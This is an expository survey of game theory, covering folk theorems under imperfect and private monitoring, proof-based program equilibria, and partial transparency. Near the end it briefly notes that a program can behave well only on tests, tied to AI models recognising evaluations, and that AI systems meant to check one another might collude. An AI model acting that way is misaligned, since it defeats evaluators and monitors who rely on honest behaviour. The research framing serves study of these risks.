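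The difficulty disappears if each player has its own alarm. Suppose that each alarm goes off after half of that player's defections and in 5% of the rounds in which it cooperates, and that a player whose alarm goes off pays the other a fine of 4.44. Defecting raises the chance of a fine by 45 percentage points, which adds 2 to the player's expected payment and cancels the gain from defecting. Players who cooperate also pay fines, but on average they receive as much as they pay, so each still averages 3. At δ = 0.9 a player would rather pay than refuse, because refusing would lead to permanent defection and a loss worth 18. Wolitzky uses a scheme of this kind to show that noise need not lower payoffs if players can tell whose behaviour a signal reflects.

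Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, turned this into a general theorem. It needs two conditions on the signal, besides the full-dimensionality condition that the ordinary folk theorem also uses:

- Each player's possible actions lead to statistically different patterns of signals, so a change in anyone's behaviour is detectable over time.
- For any two players, there is some pattern of play from which no deviation by one looks the same, statistically, as a deviation by the other.

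Given these conditions, sufficiently patient players can get arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above their minimax payoffs. They don't need to transfer money, because the player with the bad signal can instead cooperate in some later rounds while the other defects. In those rounds the two players get a total of 5 instead of 6, but the average loss shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1.

The signal must be informative about who did what, but it doesn't have to be accurate. It also needs enough possible values. When two players have two actions each, the second condition requires at least three different signals, so a single on/off alarm cannot satisfy it. Levin adds that price wars like those in Green and Porter's model are unavoidable only if the firms must all behave alike.

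Players who cannot pay fines generally fall slightly short of full efficiency. If every signal can occur whatever they do, an equilibrium that gave them exactly 3 per round would have to keep giving them 3 after every signal, so no signal could lead to punishment.

### When a better signal helps

Better monitoring should make cooperation easier, and Kandori (1992) proved a version of this for public signals in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. He used the statistician David Blackwell's definition, in which one signal is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. Any payoffs that pure-strategy equilibria can support under the less informative signal are also available under the more informative one, and there may be others.

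For example, an alarm that catches 90% of defections and has a 2% false alarm rate is better than the alarm that catches 50% and has a 5% false alarm rate. Players with the better alarm could imitate the worse one by randomly ignoring 45% of warnings and adding a warning in 4% of quiet rounds, so they can do anything that the worse alarm allowed. The better alarm also raises the maximum symmetric payoff from 2.78 to 2.95.

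Wolitzky's statement of the theorem adds the condition that the average of several possible future payoffs must itself be an equilibrium payoff. This is needed because imitating a noisier signal means replacing those payoffs with their average. A public coin toss guarantees that the condition holds, because it can decide which equilibrium the players follow.

Blackwell's definition leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Under it, an alarm that catches 90% of defections but goes off in 20% of cooperative rounds is neither more nor less informative than the alarm with rates of 50% and 5%. The maximum symmetric payoff with the more sensitive alarm is lower, at 2.43. A monitor that catches more cheating can therefore leave the players worse off if it also raises more false alarms.

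Kandori's result is also about the whole set of equilibria, which may gain bad outcomes as well as good ones. It applies only to a public signal in an otherwise unchanged game. Information that arrives faster or reaches players in other ways can make cooperation harder.

How accurate monitoring must be depends on patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, found a limit that holds for every Nash equilibrium, whether the signals are public or private:

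gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. The variance is that of a player's equilibrium payoffs. If detectability is small relative to 1 − δ, players behave almost as they would in a single encounter. If it is large enough relative to 1 − δ, a folk theorem holds for public signals. Patience can therefore make up for poor monitoring, but the square root limits how much. No single signal can determine the whole future, because the signals in later rounds must affect it too.

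### When each player sees something different

Everything so far depends on the players seeing the same signal, so that they all know when a punishment has begun. In Stigler's account of cartels, each firm sees only its own sales. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of such games to this lack of common information. A firm whose sales fall doesn't know whether its rivals have seen any sign of trouble, so it can't tell whether they expect a price war.

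Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, shows how serious this is with a two-round game. The first round is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains 1 by cheating a cooperator. In the second, each player chooses "good" or "bad". They get 3 each if both choose good, 1 each if both choose bad, and nothing if their choices differ. If they can see each other's first move, they can agree to choose good after mutual cooperation and bad otherwise. A cheater then gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in the second.

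Now suppose instead that each player gets a private signal of the other's move, that each signal is 99% accurate, and that the errors are independent. Row cooperates and sees a signal that Column has defected. If both are following the agreement, Column has certainly cooperated, so Row concludes that the signal is wrong. Column's own signal has a 99% chance of showing that Row cooperated, in which case Column will choose good. Row gets 2.97 on average by choosing good and 0.01 by choosing bad, so Row ignores the signal and chooses good. Column can foresee this, and so can defect in the first round without expecting to be punished.

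The same reasoning applies at any level of accuracy short of certainty. If their errors are independent, the players defect in the first round of every equilibrium in which each strictly prefers its strategy to the alternatives. But in this game accuracy matters less than whether the players see the same signal. If they nearly always do, Row can infer from a bad signal that Column has probably seen it too and will choose bad, so the threat works again.

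Even a small chance of disagreement restricts the strategies that players can use. Wolitzky reports that George Mailath and Stephen Morris showed that equilibria generally survive such disagreement if players have strict incentives and look back only a limited number of rounds. Under grim trigger, players look back to the first round, so one disagreement can affect play for ever.

Players can also restore a shared history by publicly announcing what they have seen. They must then have a reason to report truthfully, but economists can analyse the game much like one with public signals.

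### Folk theorems for private signals

Cooperation is also possible without announcements. Ely and Välimäki (1999) proved in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* that two players can obtain any feasible payoffs above the minimax level if they are patient enough and their signals are accurate enough, even when the signals are private and independent.

Their approach makes each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so neither needs to guess what the other has seen. Suppose each player is in either a good state, where it cooperates, or a bad state, where it defects. A player in the good state who sees a defection moves to the bad state with probability a. A player in the bad state who sees cooperation moves to the good state with probability b.

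If signals are perfect, a player gets 3 per round against a partner in the good state and 1 against a partner in the bad state. A player who defects against a partner in the good state gains 2 now but, with probability a, loses 2 in every later round, so the player is indifferent if a = (1 − δ)/δ. A player who cooperates with a partner in the bad state loses 1 now but, with probability b, gains 2 in every later round, so the player is indifferent if b = (1 − δ)/(2δ). At δ = 0.9, players punish one in nine defections and forgive after one in eighteen acts of cooperation.

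If each signal has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a rises to 11.5% and b to 5.8%, and both players remain indifferent in both states. Players who start in the good state each get about 2.98 per round. The strict equilibrium in the two-round game broke down under the same kind of error.

In 2006 Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski extended the folk theorem for almost perfect private signals from the prisoner's dilemma to repeated games in general. In *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Sugaya (2022) showed that the signals need not be almost perfect. The theorem holds for nearly all two-player games, without communication or public coin tosses, if each player's signal has enough possible values.

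It is less clear that real players would behave this way. In Ely and Välimäki's equilibrium, a player responds to a bad signal even though it gives no information about what the partner did and the player gains nothing by responding. Wolitzky asks what would happen if players slightly preferred one action or the other, and this preference changed from round to round. The preference, rather than the irrelevant signal, would presumably decide what an otherwise indifferent player does.

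The punishment must also match the other player's patience, δ, exactly. With perfect signals, the right probability of punishing a defection is 11.1% if δ is 0.9 but 5.3% if δ is 0.95. Cavounidis and colleagues show that uncertainty about δ matters more as monitoring gets worse. They also prove that players of the prisoner's dilemma defect in every round if signals are private and independent and strategies must be optimal for every sufficiently high δ.

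## Can players who read each other's programs cooperate in a single encounter?

Players who meet only once cannot punish cheating in later rounds, but they can still cooperate if each can read the rule the other will follow.

In a program game, sometimes called an open-source game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's source code, then cooperates or defects. The players get the payoffs that the ordinary game assigns to those moves. Researchers have begun using language models to write the programs, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

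If Row submits program p and Column submits q, Row's move is p(q), the output of p when it reads q, and Column's move is q(p). The pair is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. If Row replaces p with p′, Row's move becomes p′(q) and Column's becomes q(p′), so Column's move can change too. In the ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma, switching to defection doesn't change the other player's move, so defecting gives a higher payoff.

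Programs may also ignore what they read. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by submitting anything else, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in any game, every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise remains an equilibrium when they submit programs that can read each other.

### Responding to rules instead of moves

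Rules that respond to the other player's move can contradict each other, as when two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) avoid this problem in *A commitment folk theorem* by making each rule respond to the other rule. For example, a shop can promise to match the price in its rival's newspaper advertisement, because that price is fixed once the newspaper is published. Programs that read each other's source code work the same way, as long as they all eventually stop and give an answer.

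Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, keep rules about moves and say what happens when those rules conflict. If several outcomes fit the rules and one is best for everybody, the players get that one, so two players who promise to copy each other both cooperate. Otherwise everyone gets the worst payoff in the game. With four or more players, this assumption can make any outcome an equilibrium, because the players can choose rules that contradict each other whenever someone deviates.

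### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

R. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 all described the simplest cooperative program. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium".

Two copies of the copy-matching program cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program, the copy-matching program defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair of copies is an equilibrium. If the other program always defects, both players get 1. If it always cooperates, the player with the copy-matching program gets 5 and the other gets 0.

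The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one has an added comment, which has no effect on what the program does, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to work out in advance which ones to cooperate with.

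### Programs that look for a proof

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a different approach, which Vladimir Slepnev had devised in an unpublished draft. A program called FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if not. Later papers call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

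DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that the program cooperates, and both players get 3. If the other program always defects, no valid proof can show that it cooperates, so DUPOC defects and both get 1.

Two copies of DUPOC are harder to analyse, but they cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it may seem that neither search for a proof can succeed. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty were asked what the two programs would do, around 95% predicted defection.

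The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It applies to Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. Let □X mean "X has a proof". The theorem states that if the system can prove □X → X, meaning "if X has a proof, then X is true", then it can prove X.

Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does. Barasz and colleagues' proof of cooperation then goes as follows:

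1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B → A. For the same reason, □A → B. Both statements follow from the programs' code, so the system can prove them.
2. A proof of "A and B" would provide a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, both programs would then cooperate. The system can therefore prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".
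4. Each program's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then X is true". Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of X. The theorem assumes that X is true if it has a proof, so if Ψ has a proof, then X is true. This is what Ψ states, so we have proved Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, X is true.

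The pair is an equilibrium because DUPOC cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate. So no program can get 5 by defecting against it, and the next best payoff is 3.

No program can defect while DUPOC cooperates, even if the two run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Critch considers the objection that, because neither program's output can affect the other's, a program would do better to print "defect" at the last moment. A program that did so would have different code, and DUPOC would have read that code.

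### A generous program that defects against itself

By the same theorem, two copies of a program that looks friendlier defect against each other. The program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect, and it never takes advantage of a cooperator. The proof of mutual defection is the one above with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

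Critch and colleagues conclude that organisations about to reveal their inner workings should first change any CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones. They imagine two organisations that inspect each other thoroughly and find that each will cooperate once it knows the other will. The two then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. Staff on each side read it, conclude that the other side will cooperate, and so cooperate too. The document would need no enforcement, because it would only trigger policies that both organisations already had.

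This argument is circular in the same way as the proof about DUPOC, but Critch and colleagues offer it as a conjecture. The argument would require inspection records that establish how an organisation will behave, and such records are much harder to produce for a group of people than for a short program.

### What a limit on the search changes

DUPOC as described so far can't be implemented, because no general method can decide whether a statement has a proof. Critch solved this by limiting the search to proofs of at most k characters. If the program finds no proof within that limit, it stops and defects.

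The limit has to be large enough. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CUPOD plays against a program that always defects. With a limit of ten characters, even the obvious proof that the other program defects is too long, so CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

For two copies of DUPOC to cooperate, the proof that they cooperate must fit within k characters. Critch shows that it does once k is large enough. One argument of fixed length covers all large values of k, and applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing that number down. The number of digits grows far more slowly than k, and a limit of a million has only seven.

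Critch's version of Löb's theorem makes this exact. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two copies of DUPOC with limit k cooperate". Suppose the system can prove that, for every k, p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. If the number of characters needed to check a proof inside the system is proportional to the proof's length, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

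The programs don't have to be identical or even written in the same programming language. Critch proves that any two programs will cooperate if each is certain to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, provided that their proof-search limits are high enough and allow for the length of the other's code. Each program must also be able to analyse the other's code. If a program's code is too tangled for a proof of its cooperation to fit within DUPOC's limit, DUPOC will defect, even if the other program would have cooperated.

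Searching for a proof by trying every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch's theorem holds for any search order, and Critch and colleagues note that a programmer could put the known proof of cooperation first, so that both programs would find it in a fraction of a second. The less alike the two programs are, the less likely a ready-made proof is to fit.

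### Two variants

Critch and colleagues also describe CIMCIC, which looks for a proof of the weaker statement "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Two copies of CIMCIC also cooperate, again by the bounded version of Löb's theorem. CIMCIC does the same as DUPOC against programs that always defect or always cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues regard DUPOC's cooperation with constant cooperators as a flaw, because DUPOC could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Like DUPOC, their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, but it must also prove that the other program would defect against a constant defector. A constant cooperator fails this second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with DUPOC and with copies of itself.

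For the second test, PrudentBot must prove that DUPOC defects against a constant defector, which means proving that DUPOC's search finds no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system could prove anything, including that the defector cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

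### A simulation that stops

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld found a way for programs to cooperate by simulating each other, without using proofs. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every program has a chance ε of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain is still going after n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. The average length is 1/ε steps, or ten if ε is 0.1. The last program cooperates, the one that was simulating it copies this move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate, even if ε is small.

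However, a defector can sometimes exploit the program. With the running example's payoffs, a player that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4ε. If ε is at most 1/2, this is no more than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

A program that randomises is harder to deter. Suppose it cooperates with probability q. The simulation is a separate run with its own random numbers, so Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q, whatever the other program's actual move turns out to be. The other player's average payoff is

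3qc + (1 − q)(1 + 4c) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

This equals 3 when q = 1, and the slope at that point is 1 − 3ε. If ε is at most 1/3, the payoff rises all the way to q = 1, so always cooperating is best. If ε is above 1/3, a player gains by cooperating slightly less often. At ε = 0.4, for example, a program that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02, while a constant defector gets 2.6.

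*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a single limit of 2/3 because T is 4 in its example. Defecting then gains 1 whether the other player cooperates or defects, and randomising has no advantage over constant defection. In the running example, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector.

The table lists each program's payoff first and its opponent's second.

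| Program | Against a copy | Against a constant defector | Against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with exact copies | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| DUPOC | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| CIMCIC | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot, with no limit on proofs | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.1 | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 | 3, 3 |
| CUPOD | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

### Do different cooperative programs cooperate with each other?

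Two players who design their programs separately may choose different approaches. Oesterheld shows that DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another, and that every pair of them is an equilibrium if ε is small enough. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself cooperates with none of them.

He proves that DUPOC and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other as follows. DUPOC cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC, so it cooperates if DUPOC does. A proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would therefore make it cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

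PrudentBot needs a small change because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with a constant defector, and so would fail PrudentBot's second test. In Oesterheld's version, a program passes this test if its probability of defecting against a constant defector meets a threshold, which must be no higher than 1 − ε.

These results mostly ignore limits on the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues (November 2026) accounted for these limits and checked the results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Critch and colleagues had left the proof system partly unspecified and assumed that it could check its own proofs efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues specified a system and proved that its checking is efficient enough for the cooperation result to hold.

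AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. A reader doesn't need to read all of them to trust the results, because the results all depend on ten definitions and an existing library of logic.

One of the new results is that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, at every search limit. CUPOD, the more trusting program, therefore gets 0. The proof uses the fact that CUPOD is DUPOC with the two moves swapped throughout its code. Swapping the moves in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so whenever one program's search succeeds, the other's does too. The two programs therefore make opposite moves when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

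Even specialists with the full code can predict a program's behaviour wrongly. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They said it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but another result shows that it defects against everyone. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so this statement is true if DIMCID defects. A proof of the statement would make DIMCID defect, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists.

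### When a failed search is hard to prove

Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. In these cases, one program will cooperate or defect only because its search for a proof fails, and the other must prove that failure within its limit on proof length.

Such a proof can be longer than the limit on the search. Consider a program that looks for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it defects. A proof of at most k characters that the search fails would also show that the program defects, so the search would have found it. Any proof that the search fails must therefore be longer than k characters, give or take the few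 lines needed to conclude that the program defects.

PrudentBot has this problem because its second test requires a proof that another program's search fails. It can use a stronger proof system if there is no limit on proofs. Duclaux and colleagues show that, under a limit, two copies of PrudentBot cooperate if the necessary proofs fit within it and defect if they don't. The same is true of PrudentBot paired with DUPOC or CIMCIC, so Oesterheld's result for these pairs may not hold for programs that a computer could run.

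### Which equilibrium do players reach?

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Programs that earned more than the average became more common. Mutual defection was an equilibrium, but all 1,000 populations with random starting shares ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, usually alongside constant cooperators and a program that does whatever its opponent would do to a constant cooperator. They also studied programs with only a partial view of each other.

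This is some evidence that being able to read each other's programs helps players reach a good equilibrium, whereas perfectly observing past moves does not. But the outcome depends on which programs are available. When the researchers added two programs, one of which defects only against DUPOC, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. With the original eight programs, the figure was 95.9% if the unsolved problem about proofs has the more favourable answer for pairs involving DUPOC. So more cooperation between particular pairs can make a whole population slightly less likely to become cooperative.

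### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues show that conditional commitments can support as wide a range of outcomes in a single encounter as repeated play can among patient players. They use the term "commitment device" for anything that chooses a player's move in response to the other player's device, such as a program, a contract or a lawyer.

In one of their examples, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can cooperate or be aggressive. Each may hire a tough or a flexible lawyer, and the lawyers know one another's types. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both clients hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3 with the running payoffs. If one client switches to a tough lawyer or no lawyer, the other's flexible lawyer is aggressive, and the client who switched gets at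 most 1. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other client does.

The general theorem states that for any two-player game with a finite number of moves, there is a set of commitment devices whose equilibria produce every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its minimax payoff. The devices are voluntary, because each player can also choose a move without committing, and the other player's device has no access to that move. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information, and proves a folk theorem for games where devices can reveal that information conditionally.

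The main idea is the same as in a repeated game. Each device plays its part in the target outcome if the other device does too, and otherwise holds the other player to its minimax payoff. But some targets require players to take turns, which is impossible in one encounter. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a game in which each player fights or gives way:

| | Column fights | Column gives way |
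|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row gives way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

In a repeated game, the players could alternate and average about 5 each. In a single encounter, they could let a shared coin toss decide who gives way. If each instead randomised separately with the same probability of fighting, neither could average more than about 3.1. Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, so they can't always reach an efficient outcome.

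Kalai and colleagues build a shared lottery into the devices. For instance, each player could secretly choose heads or tails at random when selecting a device. Row would fight if the choices match, and Column would fight if they don't. Neither player can bias the result as long as the other chooses at random.

Readable devices also make some punishments harder to carry out. In some games a punisher must be unpredictable, but the offender's device could read the punisher's move and prepare for it. One remedy is to choose the punishing move at random in advance and also punish any device that responds to that choice.

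### What replaces patience

The commitment folk theorem does not depend on the discount factor, because punishment takes place in the same encounter as the defection. The size of the temptation may not matter either. If T is raised to 21, grim trigger works only for much more patient players, but two copies of DUPOC are unaffected because no program ever gets T against them. The increase does matter for Oesterheld's program, where ε would have to be at most 0.1 to deter even a constant defector.

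A commitment also makes a threat credible even if the player would not otherwise want to carry it out. Colin, for example, would lose by cancelling a greedy division, but a device could cancel it automatically. Commitment doesn't ensure a fair result, however. Row could offer a device that always defects unless Column accepts the same lopsided split as in the repeated game, 4 for Row and 1.5 for Column. If Column accepts, a lottery decides whether Row defects.

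Players need more than a record of past moves to cooperate in a single encounter. Each must be able to read the other's program before either moves, and the program it reads must be the one that determines the other's move. If Column could replace its program after Row's program had read it, Column could switch to one that always defects and get 5, leaving Row with 0.

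## What if the view is partial, costly or out of date?

Cooperation between programs in a single encounter depends on the assumptions that each program can read all of the other's code, that reading it takes no time or money, and that the code it reads is the code that acts. AI systems in use today rarely meet these conditions. A company may let others query a model without showing them its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inspecting a model takes time and money, and its owner can change it after the inspection.

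### A belief instead of the code

Duclaux and colleagues relax the first assumption by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent could have submitted. If Column submits DUPOC, for instance, Row's program might receive a belief that assigns 70% to DUPOC and 30% to a similar program. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each possible program produces.

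If the belief always gives probability 1 to Column's actual program, this is the ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever Column submits, Row's program always makes the same move, so choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Between these extremes, the information helps only if it reveals something about behaviour. Suppose Column can always replace its program with one that looks the same to Row but makes a different move. Row's program then can't base its response on what Column does. If both players can make such replacements, equilibria in which neither player randomises have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. If 1% of Column's code determines its move, Row could read the other 99% and be no better off.

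Testing a program without reading it has the same weakness. If Row sees only how Column's program behaves on a set of test inputs, Column can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. Tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish the real encounter from a test. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the concern that AI models may recognise when they are being evaluated.

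### How much do the programs need to see?

Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much transparency is needed for cooperation, using the same eight programs and payoffs as in their simulations of full transparency. Each program computed what it would do against every opponent it might be facing. It then added up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperated if the total reached a threshold called its caution.

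The beliefs gave more probability to programs that resembled the actual opponent. In one set of beliefs, resemblance depended on behaviour, so two programs were more alike if they treated fewer of the eight programs differently. In the other, it depended on the structure of their source code. The transparency level, t, is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so at a t of 0.5 the signal gives one and a half bits on average.

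The researchers computed all the equilibria at 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution, and reran the population simulations. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency (t) rose. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but full cooperation had become one too, and every simulated population reached it.

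| Caution | Lowest t for full cooperation, behavioural signal | Lowest t for full cooperation, source-code signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programs that cooperate only when certain that the opponent will cooperate need full transparency. Less cautious programs can cooperate with much less information, but they lack DUPOC's protection against exploitation. Such a program may cooperate because it believes its opponent probably will too, but the opponent may still defect.

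Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and mutual cooperation averaged about 20%. The thresholds also depend on the unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If the more favourable answer is correct, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher levels of caution, fully cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear as transparency rises and then return. More transparency therefore doesn't always help, even in this small set of programs. Duclaux and colleagues also use cooperation to model collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another, so it is not their goal.

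### Seeing only how similar the other player is

A probability for every possible opponent is still a lot of information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues reduce it to a single number, which measures how different the two players' programs are.

In their simplest example, the payoffs are those of the running example, except that T is 4 instead of 5. Each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the difference it receives is no greater than that threshold. The difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

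Suppose Row lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so Row's program defects 20% of the time, but Column's program also detects the gap and defects 10% of the time. Row's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, so Row has no reason to make the change.

With T at 5, the same change would raise Row's payoff to 3.08, so full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. In the best equilibrium between programs of this kind, the thresholds are 2/3, and each player cooperates two thirds of the time and averages about 2.56. So the size of the temptation matters for these programs, although it doesn't for two copies of DUPOC.

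With the right measure of difference, this single number can support every outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff. But the proof uses a measure tailored to the outcome, which may classify two quite different programs as similar. A more natural measure treats both players alike and rates no program as more similar to a given program than an exact copy. With such a measure and one further condition, the best equilibrium in games like the one with T at 4 gives both players the same payoff, which excludes the unequal outcomes that full transparency allows.

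Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate by responding to similarity. They used a more complex prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −5. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection. Without extra training, a network gains nothing by responding to similarity until its opponent does so too. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents. Partial cooperation emerged in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77.

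### Language models that receive a similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so in 70% of its responses, but it never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every score.

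Kundu and colleagues represent the cooperative models' reasoning by assuming that a player who changes its strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability b. In the running example, a player who switches from cooperation to defection expects a payoff of b + 5(1 − b), which is no more than the 3 from continued cooperation if b is at least 1/2. Deterring occasional defection requires a higher b. A player who defects 1% of the time gains 0.02 but expects to lose about 0.03b because the other may do the same, so b must be at least 2/3.

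This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Under causal decision theory, a player should consider only what its choice would cause, so it should defect even against a copy of itself. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this dispute by analysing the choices of the people who submit the programs. If one of these people submits a different program, the similarity signal changes, which does cause the other program to act differently.

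The language models had no such reason to rely on the score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, so an opponent might be able to exploit them by faking a high one.

### Plans that may leak

In another approach, a player can't read the other's program but may find out that the other has changed its plans. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives the example of two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Each firm discusses the decision privately with its board, but news of the decision may leak in time for the other firm to respond.

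With the running payoffs, suppose Row plans to cooperate but considers defecting, and believes that Column will learn of the change with probability ε and then defect too. Defecting is worth 5(1 − ε) + ε, or 5 − 4ε, so Row sticks to its plan if ε is at least 1/2. This is the same threshold that the discount factor must meet under grim trigger, with the chance of a leak in place of the chance of another round.

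Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, add the possibility that the other player would have defected anyway. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b. A player who expects the other to cooperate with probability β, and to notice a defection with probability α, does better by cooperating when αβb > c. If b is three times c and the other player cooperates 80% of the time, α must be above about 42%.

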